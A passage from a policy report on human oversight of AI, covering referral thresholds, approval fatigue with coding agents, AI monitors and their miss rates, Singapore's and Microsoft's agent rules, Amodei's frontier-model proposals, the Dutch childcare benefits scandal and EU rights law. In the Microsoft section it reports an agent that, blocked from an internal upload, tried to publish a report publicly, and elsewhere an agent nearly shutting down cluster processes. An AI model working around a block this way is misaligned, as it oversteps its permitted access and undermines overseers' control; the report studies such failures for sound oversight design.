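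This is also the main difficulty with sending only doubtful cases to a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 policy topics. Under each of eight reasonable setups, the model's choices matched those of human coders on 68% to 70% of questions. A rule that referred every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of answers for review under one setup and 41.0% under another.

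Sending reviewers only the questions on which the setups disagreed would have missed many errors, because all eight setups gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different topic. Yorke did not test actual reviewers, so the experiment shows which cases they would have seen but not how many errors they would have corrected.

A better rule might refer a case to a person when the person is likely to improve on the system's decision, which is not always when the system is unsure. Finding those cases requires data on how people and the system perform separately and together. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to compare bail decisions made by judges alone, by judges with a risk score and by the risk score alone.

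The evidence for training people on a system's known errors is mostly indirect. The cadets' results are encouraging, but their training covered much more than AI errors. Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of training, in which some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

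Feedback from real cases could serve as ongoing training. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment asked for it, along with clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The Joint Research Centre did not test whether such feedback would have changed the professionals' choices.

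None of these experiments tested a second reader, but the model gives a rough estimate of the effect. The overseer who corrected 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 4% of correct outputs raised the total from 500 errors to 580. If a second person with the same rates independently checked every case, and an override counted only when both agreed, they would correct 36% of errors and wrongly override 0.16% of correct outputs, for a total of about 335 errors. If either person could override alone, the total would be about 825.

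If both readers see the same misleading score and make exactly the same mistakes, the total goes back to 580 at twice the cost. The second reader would therefore need to form a view before seeing the AI's output or the first reader's decision.

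## Overseeing AI agents and systems too fast to check step by step

A radiologist or a recruiter judges one output at a time. An *AI agent* carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself, so its overseer may face hundreds of actions before there is a finished result to judge. For example, an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices might open emails, match each invoice to an order, correct records, write to suppliers and schedule payments.

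Nearly all of these actions are correct, so approving them soon becomes a habit. Some also take effect before anyone can review them. A wrong note in a supplier's record can wait for the monthly check, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. A single command can also do a lot of damage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how an automated check stopped an agent at the company from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster.

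The overseer may also understand the work less than the agent does. Someone who never learned to program can see whether a website looks right, but can't tell whether a command will erase the customer database. Gaube and colleagues include agents among the systems that need new forms of oversight, and accept that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system at all.

### How many agents one person can follow

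The approval load is the number of approvals multiplied by the time each one takes. In this illustration, the invoice agent takes 240 actions an hour, or one every 15 seconds. A reviewer can spend 45 minutes of each hour on approvals and needs the rest for questions and breaks. The number of agents the reviewer can follow is 45 minutes divided by the review time each agent needs per hour.

| What needs approval | Approvals per agent per hour | Seconds per approval | Review time per agent per hour | Agents per reviewer |
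|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, at a glance | 240 | 3 | 12 minutes | 3 |
| Every action, with care | 240 | 30 | 2 hours | None |
| One action in 20 | 12 | 60 | 12 minutes | 3 |
| One action in 100 | 2.4 | 120 | about 5 minutes | 9 |

Glancing at every action for three seconds takes a reviewer as long as spending a full minute on one action in 20. The longer reviews are far more useful, but only if the company has picked the right actions to review.

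The table also overstates how many agents one reviewer can follow, because several may ask for approval at once and the reviewer has to remember what each was doing. If remembering adds a minute to each approval, a reviewer who checks one action in 20 can follow only one agent.

### What people do when they supervise agents

Anthropic has measured how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. The tool used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, although some rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach.

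Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers added very little to the automated check. They blocked only 6 commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

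These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and knew less about which files mattered than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that it could safely remove the prompts. An independent team would need to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code.

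Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the manual approvers may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted on the blog The Greek Courier, followed users as they gained experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study, this rose to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

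Experienced users thus seem to move from in the loop to on the loop, approving fewer individual actions but stepping in more often. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. Some users also had longer to watch, as the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although half of all runs still lasted less than about 45 seconds.

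Many users avoid frequent approval prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skipped them entirely. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore have less oversight than one that requires approval for only a few.

### Safeguards that need fewer approvals

The invoice company could require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier or sending more than €5,000. Claude Code's automated check follows a similar principle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without this check, because the user can review the edits later. Actions that could do more damage go through the check. Drawing the line is difficult because small actions can add up. Twenty payments of €4,900 would each fall below the €5,000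 threshold, so the invoice company also needs a limit on the daily total.

Limits on access work even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent can read suppliers' bank details but has no permission to change them, a distracted reviewer cannot let a change through. The drawback is that somebody has to set up new permissions whenever the agent's job changes.

A stop control works only if someone notices the problem in time. If a supervisor takes five minutes to notice, the invoice agent will have taken another 20 actions. Stopping halfway can also cause trouble, for instance if the agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore refers to a stop that leaves the system in a safe state.

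Logs let the company find out afterwards what the agent did, and reviewers can check a random sample of them. Sampling finds common faults quickly but often misses rare ones. The agent takes 9,600 actions in a 40-hour week. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 100 random actions has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000.

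An AI monitor can check every action an agent takes and alert a person to suspicious ones. Anthropic's monitor does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the same rates applied to the invoice agent, with about 10 dangerous actions a week, the monitor would catch eight, miss two, and block about 38 harmless actions. A person could review all 46 alerts in under four hours, at five minutes each. Only one alert in six would involve a dangerous action, but reviewing the alerts is a much better use of the person's time than approving 9,600 actions.

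The two missed actions would never reach the reviewer, so the company would still need to limit access to contain the damage. A monitor that blocks actions without telling anyone is an automated safeguard rather than human oversight. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

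### Singapore's framework and Microsoft's draft code

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, combines several of these safeguards. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and to require human approval at checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.

In October 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026) writes in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways. Organisations use it to check which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made. These checks can reveal problems that don't show in the final result. For example, an invoice agent might pay the right amount to the right supplier but open confidential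 payroll files along the way.

Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes the kit as a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, and warned that "no single safeguard is sufficient". Accreditation could help a small company that can't judge a tester's competence itself.

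The guidance may soon change. Singapore's government is testing agents in its own work and strengthening its frameworks as agents become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

Microsoft's draft code describes how the AI model itself should behave. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company published the draft on 14 September 2026 and that it covers only Microsoft's in-house models. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the 37-page text is meant to guide model development from 2027.

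THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement applies to cases like one at Anthropic, where an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An agent following Microsoft's rule would have reported that the upload had failed.

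Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no evidence of how well its models would follow it. A written rule that a model must accept shutdown doesn't give anyone the means to shut it down. A company using such a model would still need the access limits and checkpoints that Singapore recommends.

### Overseeing the developer

Checkpoints depend on reviewers being able to recognise a bad action. If an AI system designs a training method that reviewers cannot follow, giving them more time for each approval will not help much. People can still oversee the developer by examining how it tests its systems, what has gone wrong, and whether it holds a system back when there are warning signs.

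Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law along these lines for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or begin using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
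- **Outside testing:** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
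- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A much more capable model would have to wait before the company could use it to improve later models.
- **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Including internal use matters because a developer can use a model for its own research long before any customer sees it. A test applied only at release would come too late to cover that earlier use.

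The proposals also depend on each other. Embedded evaluators could learn a great deal about a company, but unless someone could act on their findings, they would be in the same position as Ofqual's advisory group, which could not change how the exam algorithm was used. A regulator that could block training but had no inside information would struggle to judge when to do so. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret.

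Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on better ones. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Either period would help only if evaluators used it to test the model and could extend it when they found a problem.

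### Objections to Amodei's plan

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford evaluators, lawyers and months of testing more easily than a new competitor can. A limit on the pace of progress could also protect whoever is ahead when it starts, because rivals would have less chance to catch up.

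*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's behaviour partly supports this, since it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind rivals that carry on. Amodei also argues that one company's defection would put the public at risk, even if all the others were careful.

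Not every critic thinks the industry has captured its regulators. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big business doesn't need to capture regulators when it is "the father of the regulations". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. It points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

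*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since called for limits, all on the same day. This makes it less likely that the idea benefits only Anthropic, but it doesn't answer Carney's objection, because the largest companies could all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

A company's motives also don't determine whether its proposal would work. The charge of regulatory capture is easier to judge from the details of a law. Critics would have a strong case if developers chose and paid their own evaluators, or if small companies with much weaker models had to meet the same requirements. Their case would be weaker if a public body appointed the evaluators, the duties applied only to the most capable models, and officials could block a model over the developer's objection. Governments would also need their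 own experts to use that power well. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton interviewed, similarly calls for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

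## How rights are protected before and after a decision

The law can protect people from bad AI-assisted decisions by making organisations examine a system before using it, and by giving the people affected a way to find out what happened and have it put right. Both protections failed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, even though civil servants reviewed the applications that the software selected.

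### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners up to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so families sometimes have to pay money back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the authority introduced in 2013 to find applications likely to be wrong.

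The authority built the model by comparing past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The model was also self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer changing it. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant and suspended those families' payments as soon as the model selected their applications.

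One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it got higher scores.

The civil servants could demand more evidence and label a parent a fraudster, but they did not see why an application had scored highly. They could not tell whether the software had reacted to an odd invoice or to a foreign passport. Parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them, and when they asked what they had done wrong, the authority often did not answer.

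Strict recovery rules then turned small mistakes into large debts. The authority could reclaim everything and stop future payments over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused repayment in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. The authority also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its anti-fraud methods, so it had a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was true.

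The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes or jobs, and others fell ill or divorced. People with an immigrant background and people on low incomes suffered disproportionately.

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator then fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the authority still held nationality data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018 that it should have deleted in 2014. The regulator later fined the authority another €3.7 million for keeping a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

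Amnesty International goes further than the regulator, calling the use of the model racial profiling and saying the secrecy around it also violated the right to an effective remedy. The government replied that asking whether someone is Dutch does not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the answer changed the score. It is less clear whether the model also discriminated by ethnicity. The regulator could not establish that the authority had processed data on ethnicity, and did not treat nationality as a direct substitute for it. Amnesty International argues that discrimination depends on how people end up being treated, regardless of what the data are called or what anyone intended.

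The model caused only some of this harm, and Amnesty International calls it a small but important part of the scandal. Officials could also select people for investigation without a risk score. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, for example, they searched their databases and investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee described the treatment of parents as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. As of 2021, the scheme did not compensate parents for discrimination by the model itself.

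Almost six years later, the compensation process is unfinished. One foundation was handling about 300 claims for extra compensation a month but needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Speed has also caused problems. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites sources close to the assessments who say that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which delayed help for actual victims.

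The children's cases are further behind. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised re-examination of all cases in which affected families' children went into care is not going ahead for now. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have put parliamentary questions to the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

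### The Article 27 assessment

The tax authority never assessed how the model might affect people's rights. Article 27 of the AI Act will require a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for systems like it once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. According to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

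These deployers must do the assessment before they start using the system and update it when something changes. They can reuse material from a data protection assessment or from the provider. They then notify the regulator of the results and register a summary in a public database, although summaries for police, migration, asylum and border systems are exempt from publication. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system.

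The table lists what the assessment must describe and how an honest assessor could have answered for the Dutch model.

| What the deployer must describe | The Dutch answer | Would it have exposed a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it uses the system | The model scores applications. A high score suspends payments, and an official then investigates. | Yes. Families lose money before anyone has checked their application. |
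| How long and how often it uses the system | Continuously, for new applications and renewals | No, but it shows how many families a fault could reach. |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Parents who claim, with higher scores for those who are not Dutch | Yes, if the assessor looks at the risk factors |
| The specific risks of harm | Wrongly stopped benefits, sudden debt, discrimination | Yes, if the assessor follows a family beyond the score |
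| How human oversight works | An official reviews high-scoring applications without knowing the reasons for the score | Yes, if the answer covers what the official can see |
| What happens if harm occurs, including complaints | The authority took two years to handle complaints and often refused access to files | Yes. Parents had no quick way to correct a mistake. |

The description of affected groups would have exposed the discrimination most directly, and the description of oversight would have shown that reviewers lacked the information they needed. But the authority could also have written that a trained official reviews every high-scoring application, which would have been true and sounded reassuring. Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures but no evidence that they work, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

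Amnesty International argues that an assessment would have enabled the authority to identify and reduce the risks. This is plausible for the citizenship factor, which anyone reading the list could have spotted. It is less convincing for the recovery rules. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of parents. The government ignored the Ombudsman's recommendations, which were not binding. The data protection regulator also says that the authority repeatedly misled it, so the authority might not have assessed itself honestly.

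The duty might not apply to simpler models. FRA warns that a narrow reading of the Act's definition of AI could exclude basic statistical methods such as logistic regression, which can also discriminate. The Dutch model fairly clearly meets the definition because it has a self-learning element. An agency that wrote a fixed list of points by hand, with the same question about citizenship, might not have to assess anything under Article 27.

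### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to support the Council's AI convention. Governments and companies can use HUDERIA voluntarily.

HUDERIA has four parts. First, the assessor looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and intended setting, and may conclude that AI is the wrong tool. The assessor then consults the people the system may affect. Third, the assessor estimates how likely and how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would reach and how far it could be reversed. Finally, the assessor draws up a plan that puts avoiding a harm first, reducing it second, and repairing or compensating for it last. The assessor repeats the work as the system or its setting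 changes.

For the Dutch model, the context stage would have been the best chance to catch what Article 27 might miss. An assessor who asked about the setting should have found the pressure to recover money and the rule that treated a missing signature as grounds for reclaiming everything, neither of which is a feature of the software. Parents could have explained during consultation what a sudden demand for tens of thousands of euros would do to them.

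The plan's order of preference also matters. The authority could have avoided the citizenship risk completely by deleting the factor, while having an official check the high scores could at best have reduced it. Under Article 27, an assessor could describe the official's check and leave the factor in place.

HUDERIA takes more work than an Article 27 assessment, and agencies don't have to use it. A government could tell its agencies to follow HUDERIA when they prepare an Article 27 assessment.

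### How organisations assess rights in practice

FRA held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviewees worked with AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks, and sometimes at bias.

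Interviewees often overlooked the right most closely connected with their own field. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security, although one provider raised the possible loss of income. An assessor who overlooked the same rights could fill in every part of the Article 27 form and still miss the main harm of the Dutch model.

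Even when organisations looked for bias, they did not always find it or act on it. One employer measured bias by gender and age. The results raised awareness but led to no new measures. The deployer of a tool that scores prisoners' risk said audits had found no bias, but an outside expert told FRA that the tool appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher scores.

The sample is small, and most interviewees were still waiting for official guidance on the Act, so practice may have improved since. But FRA had found the same focus on data protection and technical matters in 2020. Awareness of discrimination had grown since then, but assessments had not necessarily improved.

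The people interviewed relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, and it was usually unclear whether anyone had tested how well their measures worked. FRA concludes that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard and is not always the best one. It also wants independent bodies with enough staff, money and expertise to check organisations' self-assessments.

The Dutch tax authority still has trouble justifying its algorithms. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the data protection regulator questioned whether more than 50 of them comply with the GDPR. The tax authority considers it an exaggeration to call them unlawful.

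### From notice to remedy

An assessment may miss a fault, so people also need protection after a decision affects them. Suppose a Dutch parent lost childcare benefits today because of a similar model, and all of the AI Act's duties were in force.

The parent would first need to know that the agency had used AI. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of the listed high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, with exceptions in law enforcement. Without notice, the later rights are of little use. A member of the public in Spain asked "how am I going to know how to complain?" when FRA interviewed them about a police tool for detecting false complaints.

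Next the parent would want an explanation. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which did the check, refused to say how it had reached that result, citing trade secrecy.

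The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot let companies refuse every request that involves a trade secret.

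With invented numbers, such an explanation to a parent in the Netherlands might have read: "Your application scored 82, and we review scores above 70. With Dutch citizenship it would have scored 64." A letter like this could have exposed the discrimination to the first parent who asked. But if the agency can choose which change to describe, it might mention a missing invoice and leave out citizenship. A regulator could prevent this by requiring agencies to disclose the factors that contributed most to the score.

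The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. In the Dutch case, as Amnesty International points out, parents with low scores, whose applications the software approved, could ask about its logic, but parents with high scores, who most needed an explanation, could not, because a civil servant had reviewed their cases. A court might decide differently since the SCHUFA ruling, under which a score can itself be the decision. Even without that ruling, the suspension of payments was arguably solely automated, because it came before any review.

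Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

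Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a new decision. To contest the result, the parent would have to use the GDPR's right to challenge solely automated decisions or the ordinary appeal against a benefits decision. Whoever hears the challenge needs the file, the reasons for the score and the power to restore payments. They also need to act quickly, because a family that wins after two years may already have lost its home.

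The last step is a remedy, which for the parent means repayment of the lost benefits and compensation for the consequences of losing them. The agency should also look for everyone else affected by the same fault, since most of them will never complain. The Dutch experience suggests that remedying a fault is far harder than preventing it, because the state has to reconstruct thousands of family histories and may pay the wrong people.

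### Whether a human reviewer protects rights

Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons people hope human oversight will make AI decisions fairer. A person may correct bias, can answer for the decision, and can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. In their example, a teacher who talks to a pupil with poor marks may learn that the pupil has a learning disability or looks after younger siblings, and can then extend a deadline or arrange support.

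The members of the public whom FRA consulted also valued human contact. A parent in Sweden wanted the final decision to belong to a teacher, and a jobseeker in the Netherlands did not want to talk only to a computer. One participant in the discussion of police software accepted that officers may be biased but still preferred dealing with a person. FRA consulted only 18 people, so their views may not be typical, but they show that being heard can matter to people regardless of whether it changes the result.

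It could also have changed many results in the Dutch case. If the rules had allowed it, an official could have rung a parent about a missing signature and cleared up the matter in minutes. But the rules left officials little or no room to adapt to a family's situation. Empathy protects people only when the reviewer has discretion, because even a sympathetic official can't help a parent if the rules require reclaiming everything over one missing signature.

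As Green argued, review can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. The EDPS likewise warns against using a human to deflect accountability. When told that an official examined the case, a parent will reasonably assume that the official knew what the suspicion was, and a minister may see no need to look at the software.

Reviewers can produce evidence that seems to confirm the system's bias. Suppose that 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and that 10% of applications in each group contain a mistake. The model sends 10% of the Dutch applications and 30% of the others to reviewers, choosing no better than chance within each group. The reviewers make no errors and find 100 mistakes among the Dutch applications and 300 among the others. If the agency counts every unchecked application as correct, it will record three times as many mistakes among non-Dutch parents, although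 both groups are equally accurate. A model trained on those records would give non-Dutch parents higher scores, and the agency could say that human reviewers had confirmed each mistake.

The published accounts do not show that this happened in the Netherlands, although the authority developed its model from applications it had already classed as correct or incorrect. Careful review of each case would not reveal the problem, because reviewers see only the applications that the model selects. The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending showed that reviewers also do not reliably correct bias in the cases they do see.

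An agency could guard against false reassurance by first assessing the system as if the reviewer approved everything. If the result would be unlawful or plainly unfair, the agency should change or drop the system rather than rely on the reviewer to correct it. The Dutch model fails this test because of the citizenship factor alone. A tool that only reminds parents of a missing document would probably pass, and a reviewer could then help by handling unusual cases. The test is too strict for systems, such as the head-scan tool, that make occasional errors but are useful because a person catches them. For those systems, the agency or hospital would need to measure how many errors people catch.

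Some systems should not go into use at all. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might be incorrect, and asked for outside feedback. The Pulitzer Center quotes an adviser who saw "unfixable problems" in using it on real people. A caseworker would have investigated each flagged application, so better review would not have answered the objection. The city piloted the model, found that it still treated groups unequally, and abandoned it.

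## How the proposals treat workers and jobs

An employer can use AI to manage its workers or to replace them. Proposals for AI laws often put both uses under a heading such as "AI and work", although the two need different remedies. A driver whom an app has wrongly suspended needs the company to restore the account, but a graduate who can't find a first job because companies have stopped hiring juniors has no decision to appeal.

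*Algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers, became familiar through ride-hailing and delivery apps but has spread well beyond them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the US, 90% of managers worked at firms with at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across the European countries surveyed. The figures include scheduling software and working-time monitors, so they don't show how often software decides who loses a job.

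### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), contains Europe's most detailed rules on algorithmic management. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, an article by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch.

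The Directive requires courts and authorities to presume that a person is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors. The rules on algorithmic management also protect genuinely self-employed people, with an exception for some of them.

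The Directive applies these rules to decisions that software takes *or supports*, so a platform that adds a token reviewer still has to explain the decision and review it on request. This avoids much of the argument over Article 22 of the GDPR, in which Uber and its drivers disputed whether the human review was real.

A platform must tell people by their first working day which systems it uses, which factors matter most in automated decisions, and what can lead to a suspension or a refusal to pay. It may not use these systems to process data about people's emotional states or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union.

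At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect people and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. Someone who checked a single rider's record would probably have found an accurate count of missed shifts. The fault becomes clear when someone asks why riders missed them, as a union representative is likely to do.

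A platform with 10,000 drivers that suspends 5% of them a year could make 1,000 suspensions in the two years before the first evaluation is due.

The Directive also goes further than the AI Act on overseers' working conditions. Platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight and may not dismiss or discipline overseers for doing this work. The Directive sets no maximum caseload, but a regulator could argue that one reviewer for thousands of alerts is not sufficient.

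Finally, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

### One driver's suspension

Suppose a driver works for a platform in a country that has copied the Directive's wording into its own law. The platform's software flags the driver because the location data for several trips look fake, but the driver's phone had lost its signal in a tunnel.

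| Date | What happens | What the Directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An employee reads the alert and suspends the account that day. | A human must decide. The driver must get written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. |
| 2 March | The driver calls the platform's contact person and learns which trips caused the alert. | The platform must explain without undue delay, and the contact person must have the necessary training and authority. |
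| 5 March | The driver asks for a review and sends evidence about the tunnel. | The driver, or a representative, may ask for a review. |
| 15 March | Deadline for correcting the suspension if it infringed the driver's rights | Two weeks from the original decision |
| 19 March | Deadline for the platform's written reply to the request | Two weeks from receiving the request |

Read literally, the Directive requires the platform to correct the mistake four days before it has to answer the driver. If a driver waited three weeks to ask for a review, the correction deadline would already have passed. A national law could avoid this problem by also setting a correction deadline that runs from the end of the review.

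The Directive does not require the account to stay open in the meantime. A driver who normally earns €100 a day would lose €1,800 between 1 March and 19 March. The driver could claim compensation, but might have to go to court for it while unable to work. The benefits agency described earlier had a better rule, under which payments continued until someone had checked the case.

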